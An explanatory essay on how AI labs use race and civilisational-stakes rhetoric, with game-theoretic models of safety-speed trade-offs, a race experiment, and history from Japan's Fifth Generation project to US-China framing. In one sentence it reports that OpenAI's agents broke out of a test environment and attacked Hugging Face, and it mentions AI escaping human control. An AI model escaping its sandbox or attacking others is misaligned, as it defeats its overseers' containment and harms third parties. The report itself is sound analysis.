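# Competitive pressure and talk of civilisational stakes in AI labs and earlier technology firms

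## Describing AI development as a race and as a turning point in history

The companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence tell the public and their own staff that they are in a race whose winner will decide how things turn out. They also say that their work puts humanity at a turning point, which may bring the end of disease or of the species. Executives often make both claims in a single speech, so the two are easily mistaken for one idea. In September 2026 Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, presented them as conflicting. Pachocki (2026) wrote in *An Alien Mind* that to race ahead regardless of the consequences "seems absurd once one internalizes the seriousness of the stakes".

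In the same essay, Pachocki explained that OpenAI directs its research at automating AI research itself, because he believes this is "the only way to remain at the frontier". He was therefore not announcing that the company would drop out of the race. He added that he did not mean a great speed-up was the right course for researchers collectively, that no lab had solved safety well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, found this reasoning circular, since Pachocki's best reason for building much smarter models quickly is the need for defences against other smart models. The rest of his position is more consistent, because the best course for one company while its rivals carry on can differ from the best course for all of them if they could agree.

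*Race framing* means describing AI development as a contest decided by who arrives first. The contest may be between companies or between countries. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reports examples of both from a single day that September. Jacob Coxon, a researcher leaving Anthropic, accused it and its rival OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Speakers switch between the two versions. For example, a lab whose closest competitor is in the same city can still cite competition with China when it asks the US government for lighter rules. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a critic who thinks the only race to human-level AI is among American companies.

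*Stakes framing* means describing the work as a turning point for humanity, for good or ill. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote hopefully in 2024 of defeating most diseases and doubling the human lifespan. Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI share human aims, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Stakes framing can also be patriotic. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* discusses an essay in which Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, warned that "the free world's very survival" was at stake.

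These variants point to different conclusions. If AI will cure diseases, there is reason to develop it quickly because people will die waiting, but if it may kill everyone, there is reason to slow down. If a nation's survival depends on developing AI first, the stakes framing and the race framing become the same argument. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) objects specifically to combining them, because doing so turns policy choices with several legitimate answers into yes-or-no questions of national survival.

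*Competitive pressure*, as distinct from talk of a race, is the harm a company suffers by moving slower than its rivals. Customers leave, investors hold back, and researchers take jobs elsewhere. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) made this distinction early, in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, treating the race narrative and an actual race as separate sources of risk. They granted that the narrative reflected something real, since industry research groups were already competing for a limited pool of talented people. A lab that avoided the word "race" would still lose staff to a competitor with a better model, and a manager can announce a race when a month's delay would barely hurt the company. Most employees probably cannot tell which situation they are in, because few of them see the figures that would show it.

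### The labs and their vocabulary

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general AI models. The journal American Affairs names OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI as the major ones and describes their internal cultures as sharply different, which is a reason for caution in generalising about what the labs believe. OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit and was valued at $852 billion by May 2026. Researchers alarmed by its pace left to found Anthropic. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and then quit, started xAI. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI division belong to much older businesses with other sources of income. As of December 2026, the strongest models available to the public come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

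Their shared goal is *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most valuable work. Definitions vary, and the choice of definition affects who can be said to have won. OpenAI's definition requires AI that can outperform humans at most economically valuable work. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) requires AI that can do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people. When OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model in early September 2026, some of its leaders spoke openly of AGI's arrival, as did Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia. The competition continued despite these claims that the goal had been reached. Pachocki's essay, published three days after the release, dealt with what comes next.

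On this view, the next step is *superintelligence*, AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. Rendall and colleagues suggest the gap could be as wide as that between people and fieldmice. The likely route is *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI does much of the research that produces its successors. Part of this has already happened. According to OpenAI figures that Kahn reports, the company's research organisation used 3.1 workdays of AI-agent effort for every workday of human labour in mid-August 2026. People still set the priorities, and they had to step in at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour jobs that agents finished successfully. By March 2028, OpenAI hopes to have a system that can choose its own research questions.

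Both framings depend heavily on this loop. If each generation of AI speeds up the making of the next, a lead of a few months could widen instead of closing, and coming first would matter more than it does in most markets. The Information reports that many researchers attach great weight to which lab gets there first. But the loop could also carry AI beyond human control before anyone has learned to keep it in check, and OpenAI admits that it does not yet know how to complete the loop safely. People who find the loop plausible therefore have more reason both to hurry and to stop than people who don't. Rendall and colleagues also report the doubters' argument that even brilliant ideas have to pass through procurement and production before they change much.

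### What the talk is good for

This framing is used most plainly in recruiting. Jasmine Sun, a San Francisco writer who has interviewed frontier-lab researchers off the record, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that about half of a friend's doctoral cohort at Berkeley had decided to finish early and take jobs at AI labs. Sun accepts that money is part of the appeal, but she thinks the scale of the movement owes more to a belief the industry spreads, that people without a financial stake in frontier AI will have no economic leverage later. Talk of high stakes can therefore recruit people through fear as well as hope. In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Barkett (2026) draws on sociologists who describe a feedback loop in which promising a technology attracts the investment, talent and legitimacy that make the promise easier to keep.

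Talk of this kind also influences what people work on after they join a lab. Pachocki wrote that OpenAI believes it could make its models better at mathematics research but does not prioritise this "because of the urgency we feel" about recursive self-improvement and about automating safety research. He uses a feeling that the staff share to explain how the company allocates scarce researchers and computers. Where employees share that feeling, managers need fewer rules and bonuses. Organisational researchers call this normative control, which means managing people by shaping what they believe and feel about their work.

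Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, identifies two decisions that people justify by pointing to a race: moving fast despite serious harm to others, and giving up on persuading competitors to slow down, because they supposedly never would. Individuals use the second justification too. Sun kept hearing a version of it when she asked researchers why they were building something they thought might displace millions of workers or worse: "If I don't do it, they're going to do it." Someone at Anthropic may reason that OpenAI, xAI and Google would carry on regardless, so it is better to be at Anthropic making a safer product, and they might as well be paid for it. This reasoning may be correct, but it is also comfortable to believe, because it leads hardly anyone to conclude that they should resign.

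Yet employees who want their company to slow down can use the same language. An employer who has said for years that the technology could kill everyone cannot easily dismiss a researcher as hysterical for believing it. Coxon resigned over this danger. Hubinger stayed, but wrote publicly that Coxon was right about the danger, while insisting that Anthropic was trying its best. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, said that about 1,337 employees had asked the US government to help pace AI progress.

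### How outsiders know what insiders hear

Almost all of this talk takes place in private, and the evidence for it comes from a few unreliable sources, of which leaked memos are the most vivid. In March 2026 somebody gave the press an internal post in which Amodei called OpenAI's staff "gullible" and its approach to a Pentagon contract "safety theater". Nolan reported in *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff ‘gullible’* (2026) that Amodei had written it within hours of the Trump administration's announcement that it was removing Anthropic from federal systems and had struck a deal with OpenAI. In a statement that Anthropic published, Amodei apologised for the tone and said the post did not reflect his "careful or considered views". Leaks over-represent bad days, because people don't leak calm memos. But the apology is also slanted, because Amodei wrote it for readers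 who included the Pentagon. The post is good evidence of what Anthropic's staff read that day, but much weaker evidence of what Amodei usually thinks.

Lawsuits make public documents that were never written for publication. Musk's suit against OpenAI, which went to trial in spring 2026, produced testimony from more than 20 witnesses and hundreds of exhibits, according to Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging*. Some of the testimony concerned the private journal of OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. But lawyers choose which lines to quote. One of Musk's filings cited his wish, on a 2017 call, that OpenAI remain "essentially" a philanthropic endeavour. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) prints longer notes from the call, in which Musk asks how to move from a nonprofit to something philanthropic that is also a corporation. He also says that the founders "must tell the story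 and not lose moral high ground", a frank remark about what a mission is for. However, OpenAI was the defendant, and it too selected and cut the passages it printed. The trial did not decide whose reading was right, because the jury found that Musk had sued too late.

Ethnographic interviews like Sun's get closer to everyday belief, but because she promised her subjects confidentiality, nobody can check the quotations or say how typical the speakers are. Sun also concedes that talk of a "permanent underclass", the people whom AI will supposedly leave with no way up, is largely an edgy joke, and that most of those who make it do not literally believe it. She still takes it seriously because she has seen people choose jobs based on it. That seems the right test, since behaviour is harder to fake than talk.

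Former employees can describe on the record what they saw, but those who speak up are mostly the ones who disagreed enough to leave, and their knowledge goes out of date. Some also have a stake in the views they promote. Shortly after publishing his essay, Aschenbrenner launched a hedge fund, which now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion and invests mainly in the energy, chips and data centres he had called for. Coxon gave up a job at one of the most sought-after employers in the world, which suggests that he is sincere but doesn't show whether he is right.

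Executives' public essays are the easiest source to get and perhaps the easiest to read too much into. Barkett compared Amodei's 2024 essay with one that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, published within weeks of it, and found the same moves in both, including the implied claim that the author's firm is indispensable. Barkett adds that close reading cannot establish whether an audience is persuaded. An engineer may find the chief executive's vision of the future unconvincing and keep working anyway.

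### Why rhetoric can be true

Rhetoric is speech meant to move people, and true statements can do that as well as false ones. A hospital that tells applicants its nurses save lives is telling the truth in order to recruit them. Similarly, whether AI development is a turning point is largely a separate question from whether calling it one serves someone's purpose. The first depends on what the systems can do and what becomes of them, and the second on who is speaking, to whom, and what the listeners do next.

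The better critics of the labs separate the question of whether beliefs about superintelligence are true from the question of what effects those beliefs have. Cal Newport, a computer scientist, thinks the pursuit of superintelligence is a fantasy but still blames it for real harm, through reckless experiments that a more modest industry would not run. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* argues that talk of extinction draws attention and regulation away from people whom automated weapons and workplace surveillance are hurting now, which could be true even if the risk of extinction were real. Transformer's account of the China race story acknowledges that some of the story's promoters are true believers with legitimate concerns, while others want government contracts or looser rules, though one person could have both motives.

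Comparing what a company says with what it does can at least partly show whether it is sincere. After Pachocki's essay, Alex Bores, a New York legislator, complained that technology companies have a long history of saying one thing and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. OpenAI's record that summer is mixed. It paused some training after its agents broke out of a test environment and attacked another company, Hugging Face, but within weeks it released a model that it rated a critical cybersecurity risk under its own rules.

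People can also make the race framing true by believing it. According to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, the contributors to a Cambridge University essay collection think the framing is powerful less because it is accurate than because it can be self-fulfilling. If the leaders of every lab expect the others to press on, each of them presses on, and the disadvantage of slowing down alone becomes as great as they all said it was.

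## What makes a competition a race, and whether AI development is one

A competition is a race if the first to finish takes a prize that the others can then no longer have, if losing it leaves them worse off, and if going faster improves a competitor's chances enough to outweigh the drawbacks. Companies can hurry without meeting these conditions. Patents create roughly this kind of race. Two drug firms may be weeks apart on the same compound, but the law gives the exclusive right to only one of them. *AI race*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a more dangerous version, in which the first team gets a disproportionate share of the benefits and each team can speed up by relaxing its safety precautions.

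In an ordinary market, the second firm to arrive can still do well, and may even do better than the first by copying what worked. Slow firms lose customers and staff, but they lose them gradually and can win them back. In other contests, the prize may harm the winner, and a competitor would be better off if nobody won. People can call any of these a race, but a sensible competitor would behave differently in each.

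### How much arriving first is worth

In *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), the law professors Arbel and Tokson argue that AI has no finish line and that a lead in it is soon lost. They are disputing the idea of a race with China, but much of their evidence concerns companies. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI, then a small lab, used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem before answering, and kept quiet about its methods. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model of the same kind. Competitors had learned from o1 that the approach worked, which was perhaps what they most needed to know.

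Leads do last in some industries. Arbel and Tokson mention stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines, where an advantage rests on factories, capital and unwritten know-how. AI knowledge spreads more easily, through papers, researchers who change jobs, and rivals who train models on the answers of a competitor's model. Customers also switch providers readily, and the labs change places on the leaderboards from month to month.

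They consider one exception, recursive self-improvement, which could widen a lead instead. They expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to let competitors catch up once their own systems reach the same stage. They may be right, but this is the most important part of their argument and the part with the least evidence.

A Lowy Institute article uses the history of the atomic bomb to show that the value of coming first depends on circumstances. The Second World War would surely have gone differently if Germany or Japan had built the bomb first. It is less clear that coming second, third or fourth made much difference to a country during the Cold War. In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, the essayist Gwern asks advocates of racing what they would do after reaching AGI a year or two ahead of a rival. If the winner would let everyone else catch up, the lead is worth only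 what it earns in the meantime.

The prize may also be real for some people and not for others. Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about risk, pointed out in Time in 2023 that most of us have little reason to care whether Meta beats Microsoft, but researchers and investors chasing fame and fortune might care a great deal. An engineer with stock options could truthfully say that she is in a race, even though her neighbours would gain nothing if she won.

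### A race in which teams trade safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) assumes that AI development is a race and calculates how much safety the competitors would choose. In its model, several teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a fixed capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

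A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its *enmity*. At an enmity of 0, the team does not mind which team succeeds, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes enmity as how a firm compares a disaster with another firm's victory. Enmity is therefore an attitude, unlike capability, and people can persuade one another to adopt it.

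In a race between two teams that know each other's capabilities, the leader has a capability advantage of Δ and chooses safety *s*. To win, the follower must set its own safety more than Δ below the leader's, so its AI will work with a probability just under *s* − Δ at best. If it stands aside, the leader wins and the follower can expect a payoff of *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the enmity between the teams. Undercutting is therefore worthwhile when *s* − Δ is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*. The leader can choose safety up to Δ/*e*, with a maximum of 1, without giving the follower a reason to undercut it. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

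If the lead is 0.2 and the enmity is 0.4, the leader's safety is 0.5. The follower's expected payoff is then 0.3 whether it undercuts or stands aside, so it has no reason to undercut. If the enmity rose to 0.8 and the leader kept its safety at 0.5, the follower would get 0.3 by undercutting but only 0.1 by standing aside, so it would undercut. To remove that incentive, the leader has to cut its safety to 0.25. This raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 75%, although neither team's ability to build AI has changed.

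Hostile talk about rivals would have this effect if people believed it. If a lab's leaders persuade staff that a competitor is reckless or power-hungry, the lab's enmity rises, because the competitor's success now looks closer to a disaster. In the algebra above, the follower's enmity limits the leader's safety, so a company in second place could make the company in first place less careful just by coming to hate the thought of losing to it.

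Talk of civilisational stakes can also lower enmity, which compares how much worse a rival's success would be than one's own with how much worse a disaster would be. If staff come to believe that a disaster means extinction, a competitor's victory seems less bad by comparison. Armstrong and colleagues do not discuss rhetoric, but their model implies that when a chief executive warns of both extinction and an unscrupulous rival, the first warning favours safety and the second undermines it. They recommend reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects.

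### More teams and more information

In the model, teams also become more dangerous as they learn more about their own and each other's capabilities, a result that surprised the model's makers. The table shows the overall chance of disaster, calculated with their formulas, for teams with the maximum enmity of 1 and capabilities anywhere between 0 and 2.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
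|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

If a team knows no one's capability, including its own, cutting safety slightly raises its chance of winning but adds danger in every case where it would have won anyway. With two teams and these numbers, cutting safety isn't worth it. When all capabilities are public, a leader who sees a rival close behind cuts precautions to stay ahead. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the risks, so a dangerous winner emerges only if every team happens to be weak. However, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity is low and capability matters little.

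Extra teams always add to the danger when capabilities are either public or completely unknown. When each team knows only its own capability, extra teams can reduce the danger if capability matters enough, because a weak team is then less likely to come first. Halving enmity reduces the danger considerably, from the 42% in the table to about 23% for two teams with public capabilities.

These percentages are not forecasts, and the model leaves out a lot. Every team has the same enmity and chooses its level of safety only once, so no team can reward a rival for holding back. Only the winner's precautions count, and a losing lab therefore cannot cause a disaster of its own. The model also excludes teams so hostile that they would prefer a disaster to a rival's success. Above all, Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the first AI would be transformative, so their model can show how a race would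 go but not whether AI development is one.

Later work supports their claims about hostility and the number of competitors. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models states competing over a risky technology, and finds that the weaker state cuts corners when the rivals are highly adversarial and it is not far behind. When the rivals are only moderately adversarial, the weaker state does not use the technology until it has caught up. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. They find that splitting the same total among more firms moves resources towards speed and raises the risk of doom.

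The finding about information has held up less well. *Information Hazards in AI Races* identifies circumstances in which public knowledge of capabilities leaves everyone better off. It also finds that a race becomes more dangerous the more the eventual loser's conduct affects safety, since the loser has less reason to be careful. Armstrong and colleagues excluded this problem by assuming that only the winner's precautions affect safety.

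### Whether the prize is worth having

In her April 2026 essay, Grace accepts that people at the labs are going as fast as they can, but argues that this doesn't make speed the best strategy, even for someone completely selfish. She imagines chess champions playing fiercely at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. Although they are playing chess, they are not in a chess tournament, and anyone they ask to make sacrifices for their victory should want to know that. She compares AI development to cities that each drag a wooden horse through their gates before their enemies can do the same. Nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers, so a city can't conclude that it should want one just because its neighbours are hauling theirs inside.

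In an ordinary arms race, a country can hope to win. In the Time article, Grace argued that the AI itself may win this one, and compared the labs to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get across by walking carefully, but one person reasons that Bob might sprint, and that he can sprint more carefully than Bob. Whether sprinting makes sense depends on facts that calling it a "race" leaves out. Grace's list includes how much extra time would improve safety, how far one lab's precautions protect everyone, and whether coming second would be a small loss or a catastrophe.

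The best reply came from a reader of Grace's essay on the forum LessWrong, who objected that the cities should be one city, because a competitor's AI that turns on its makers will harm everybody else as well. A lab that leaves its own horse outside therefore gains no protection. The reader concluded that when others are racing, a lab that stays out loses unless it trusts them to make AI safe at least as well as it could. This is a serious objection to the Trojan horse image, but Grace's thin ice image already allows for it, because there everyone falls in together.

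A 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, shows how both of them could be right. Suppose that a competitor gains *W* by winning and loses *D* in a disaster, and that *p* is the chance that whoever builds superintelligence loses control of it. If the other side pauses, building alone is worthwhile only when (1 − *p*)*W* is greater than *pD*, which means *p* must be below *W*/(*W* + *D*). If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, that threshold is 10%.

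Below that level the contest is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side prefers to build regardless of what the other does, even though both would be happier if neither did. Above it, the contest is a stag hunt, in which each side wants to pause if the other will pause, but to build if the other will build. The reader's reply to Grace is correct about how to respond to a rival who is already racing, but it does not show that a lab should race against one who would stop. In a stag hunt neither side wants to cheat on an agreement that it expects the other to keep, so the difficulty is assuring each side that the other will keep it.

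The essay notes that Amodei and Musk have both put the chance of AI takeover at 10% or more, which would make an agreement feasible under those assumptions. One commenter doubted that the people in charge value the outcomes this way. An executive may believe that if superintelligence arrives soon, they will live more or less forever instead of dying of old age, which makes *W* enormous. In the essay's terms, hopeful talk about the stakes raises *W*, and talk of extinction raises *D*.

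A competitor can also have good reason to race for a prize it wishes did not exist. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, firms above a critical market size race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Tan argues in *The Suicide Region* that the United States and China are speeding up, while admitting that AI could end in catastrophe, because each fears the other will move first. Under standard investment theory, such uncertainty should make them wait. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) also assumes that countries act in their own interest, but finds that this could lead them to a moratorium. The models disagree because they make different assumptions about the size of the prize, the odds of winning it and the danger, and nobody has measured any of these well.

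Grace also argues, without relying on game theory, that people worried about AI treat any economic incentive as irresistible, when real incentives are limited (*Let's think about slowing down AI*, 2022). Societies often forgo valuable technologies. US regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide, and hardly anyone pursues human cloning. These cases show that restraint is possible, but they are weaker evidence about AI, because nobody thought that the first country to clone a person would dominate the rest.

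### When profit-seeking firms would slow down

The models so far let each competitor choose only once. Real labs can watch their rivals and speed up or slow down in response. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can do this continuously. Safety research advances at a steady rate that neither firm controls. There is no danger while the more advanced firm's AI stays within what that research can handle. Beyond that point, both firms face a continuing risk of a disaster that would end their profits for good, and the risk can grow as the AI gets further ahead of safety research. Each firm earns more as its own AI improves and less as its rival's does.

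The firms care only about profit, but they may still prefer to slow down. Suppose that two evenly matched firms would see their profits grow by 20% a year if both raced, and that safety research advances at half of the firms' top speed. If both slowed to match it, their profits would grow by 10% a year. Under Fudenberg and Koh's formula, slowing down together is better for both once the effective risk of disaster from racing exceeds about 10% a year.

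Either firm may break a deal that would benefit both, because a firm that pulls ahead takes profit from the other. Fudenberg and Koh therefore look for equilibria, which are pairs of strategies where neither firm could do better by changing only its own. When the risk is low, the firms race. When it is high, racing by both firms is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm in the lead would gain by easing off even if its rival never did. The leader's AI creates the danger, so the leader can reduce it alone. At intermediate levels of risk, racing and pacing are both equilibria, so two firms will race if they expect each other to race, but with the same technology and profits at stake they could also pace if they expected each other to.

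Pacing is easier to sustain when safety research is faster and firms are more patient about profits. But the racing equilibrium would remain even if safety research moved almost as fast as AI could. Pacing becomes harder when firms can hide new capabilities until release, because a firm that stops pacing can then build a larger lead before its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh therefore favour transparency, whereas Armstrong and colleagues found that less information made the race safer. In a contest with one move, a firm can use information about a close rival only to cut precautions, but in a continuing contest it can also use it to check that its rival is holding back, and do the same.

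### People playing a race game

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested some of these ideas on people. Their game builds on the kind of model in *To regulate or not* (2019), where developers who ignore safety move faster and avoid a cost that careful ones pay. They recruited participants online, paired them as rival companies and analysed the choices of 338 people. In each round, both players chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and earned them more immediately. The game lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a one in five chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units of play money, while a player could earn at most 2.4 in a single round. However, each Unsafe choice added to the chance that a winner would lose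 everything earned in the game.

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two main predictions, and both failed. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% chose Unsafe about as often as those facing 60%, and players' general appetite for risk did not predict their choices. The researchers then searched the data for other patterns, and the clearest was imitation. When the two players were level and a participant had just played Safe, the odds of their choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just played Unsafe.

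The evidence for the claim in the title is weaker. When both players had just played Safe, people who were further ahead were less likely to choose Unsafe, but the result was statistically significant only after the researchers accounted for first-round choices, and then barely (p = 0.048). Among participants who had just played Unsafe against a Safe opponent, those further ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. Fernández Domingos and Han also warn that their exploratory results do not establish cause and effect. Since every participant had a rival, the experiment cannot show how much riskier people become when they have one. The players also risked only their own winnings, whereas a lab that cuts corners may endanger people who have no share in its profits.

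*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) tested frontier language models in the same kind of game and found that they adopted more extreme policies than people did and varied less. This is a reason not to substitute models for human players in such experiments.

### Whether talk of a race can start one

In 2018, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh examined risks including corner-cutting on safety and governance and a greater chance of conflict. They also looked for alternative descriptions of AI development that would encourage cooperation. Talk of a race could by itself do harm if, for example, a company with a comfortable lead skipped checks because its staff believed they were losing. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), drawing on their paper, argues that people who think in terms of a race come to see ethical considerations as "impediments", and that precaution and dialogue between research groups suffer whether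 or not the race is real.

The stronger claim is that talk of a race creates one. Arbel and Tokson explain how this could happen between countries. One government speeds up because it believes it is in a race, another sees the extra investment as a threat and responds, and each then has new evidence that it was right. Similarly, Rendall and colleagues fear that American policy will provoke China into racing to superintelligence, which they do not think it is yet bent on doing. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a country is substantially less likely to race if its rival holds back. It also points to signs that no real race was under way at the time, such as modest government spending on cutting-edge AI, researchers moving freely between labs and countries, and many leading models that anyone could download. Those signs describe 2025, and they are better evidence about a race between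 states than about one between companies, which may compete hard for researchers precisely because researchers are free to move.

Fudenberg and Koh's results suggest a limit to the claim that talk of a race can bring one about. Profit-seeking firms will race if the danger is low enough, however their leaders describe the situation, and always racing is not a stable strategy for them if the danger is high enough. In between, firms do whatever they expect their rivals to do, so talk can decide the outcome. Talk could also move a competitor from one situation to another by changing how bad a rival's victory seems or how likely people think a disaster is. This is a plausible account of how a race narrative could fulfil itself, but it comes from theory. Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment on human players varied only the risk, so it does not show what happens when people hear the same contest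 described differently.

If expectations matter this much, talk of restraint could also be self-fulfilling. In September 2026 Amodei called for pacing, or slowing AI development so that safety work can keep up, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind soon voiced support. Each of them now has some reason to expect the others to hold back. But they cannot see what is running in one another's data centres, and the longer a lab can keep a new capability to itself, the more it stands to gain by breaking its word.

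## Rivals abroad, from Japan in the 1980s to China today

When the heads of American labs talk about slowing down together, somebody asks about China. AI researchers faced a similar concern in the early 1980s, when Japan seemed about to take over their field. Enough time has passed to check the warnings about Japan against what happened.

### Japan's Fifth Generation and the American response

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) began a ten-year project to build a "fifth generation" of computers, after those based on vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits and microprocessors. The new machines were meant to run many processors at once and to reason. MITI's planners chose logic programming, in which a programmer writes down facts and rules and the computer answers a question by proving what follows from them. Workstations of the time could make about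 100,000 logical inferences per second, and the planners wanted a prototype that could make between 100 million and a billion.

Foreigners took this seriously because MITI had already guided Japanese successes in steel, cars, consumer electronics and memory chips. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist, and the writer Pamela McCorduck spread the alarm in their 1983 book *The Fifth Generation*. They argued that knowledge would become the main source of national wealth, that Japan had understood this first, and that the United States needed a national effort of its own. Feigenbaum had pioneered expert systems, programs that apply specialists' rules to problems such as medical diagnosis, and had co-founded companies to sell them.

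Japan was surprisingly open for a rival. It invited Britain to join its Fifth Generation computer project, but Britain set up its own Alvey programme instead. Ehud Shapiro, an Israeli computer scientist, visited the project's Tokyo institute in 1982 and invented a programming language there that changed the project's direction. He reported that the Japanese wanted to refute the accusation that they exploited foreign knowledge without contributing any.

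American officials saw the project as another Sputnik, the Soviet satellite whose launch in 1957 had started the space race. They responded with the Strategic Computing Initiative, which ran from 1983 to 1993 and cost the Department of Defense $1 billion, about three times what Japan spent. Its managers promised machine intelligence within ten years. They expected better chips to make better software possible, and planned to use the software in a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system for managing naval battles. The programme did not produce machine intelligence, and the Pentagon cut its AI funding sharply in the late 1980s, but the work on the vehicle laid foundations for later driverless cars.

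In 1982 a group of American computer and chip makers founded the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC) to pool some of their research. It was the first research consortium in the American computer industry, and its founders hired Bobby Ray Inman, a retired admiral who had run the National Security Agency, to lead it. The members paid tens of millions of dollars a year for shared work on computer design, chip packaging, software and AI. In 1984 Congress reduced the antitrust risk for competitors doing joint research. MCC's best-known AI project was Cyc, an attempt to write down common-sense knowledge by hand, which became a separate company in the mid-1990s. MCC closed in 2000, long after fear of the Fifth Generation had faded.

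The Japanese lead never appeared. By the time the project ended in 1994, it had built five working parallel machines, advanced the theory of logic programming and trained a generation of researchers. But ordinary processors had improved so quickly that off-the-shelf workstations were faster than the project's specialised machines, and hardly anyone wanted to buy a computer that worked by logic programming. The project cost a little under ¥57 billion, or about $320 million, much less than the $1.5 billion IBM spent on research in 1982 alone.

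### How China became the rival

According to Transformer's 2026 investigation, American fears of losing an AI race to China date from 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Altman soon warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions of dollars in public money so that OpenAI could match it. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. The investigation draws on a paper that its author wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Shakeel Hashim and Coleman Snell.

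Other companies also cited competition with China when they opposed regulation or sought government spending. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, testifying to the Senate after a scandal over Facebook users' data, warned that restricting American work on facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. Palantir and Scale AI, which sell to the military, cited China when they asked for a larger Pentagon AI budget, and both won big contracts, worth up to $10 billion in Palantir's case. In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing SB 1047, a California bill that would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before release, on the grounds that it would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its suggestions to the Trump administration for a national AI plan, and cited it in every proposal, including one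 to relax copyright limits on training data.

Lobbyists keep using the argument because it works. The investor Marc Andreessen has said that policymakers who favour regulation change their position once he brings up China, Responsible Statecraft reports. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), an analysis of US hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024, identifies what it calls AI nationalism, the belief that American companies are building technologies that promote the country's culture, values and interests. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, cited in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, a Republican and a Democrat both spoke of beating China, and Altman asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

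The companies agree that China is the rival but disagree about how to respond. Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025) covers an event where Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that selling advanced chips to China was "mortgaging our future as a country". Lisa Su, who runs the chipmaker AMD, wanted the very best chips to stay restricted but thought it would be good to get American technology out into the world. Nvidia told the government that America wins by sharing its technology. All three companies may be sincere, but each recommends what suits its business. Anthropic has Chinese competitors that need those chips, while AMD and Nvidia have chips to sell.

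What US officials mean by winning has also changed. Many Biden officials feared that whichever country reached AGI first would dominate permanently. Under Trump, the White House's AI adviser David Sacks said winning meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack". A government pursuing Sacks's goal would export the chips that a government trying to reach AGI first would keep at home.

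At least some of the officials who heard these warnings believed them. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes Axios reporters who wrote in January 2025 that senior Biden officials talked about ethics, misinformation and jobs in public, but in private every conversation came back to China.

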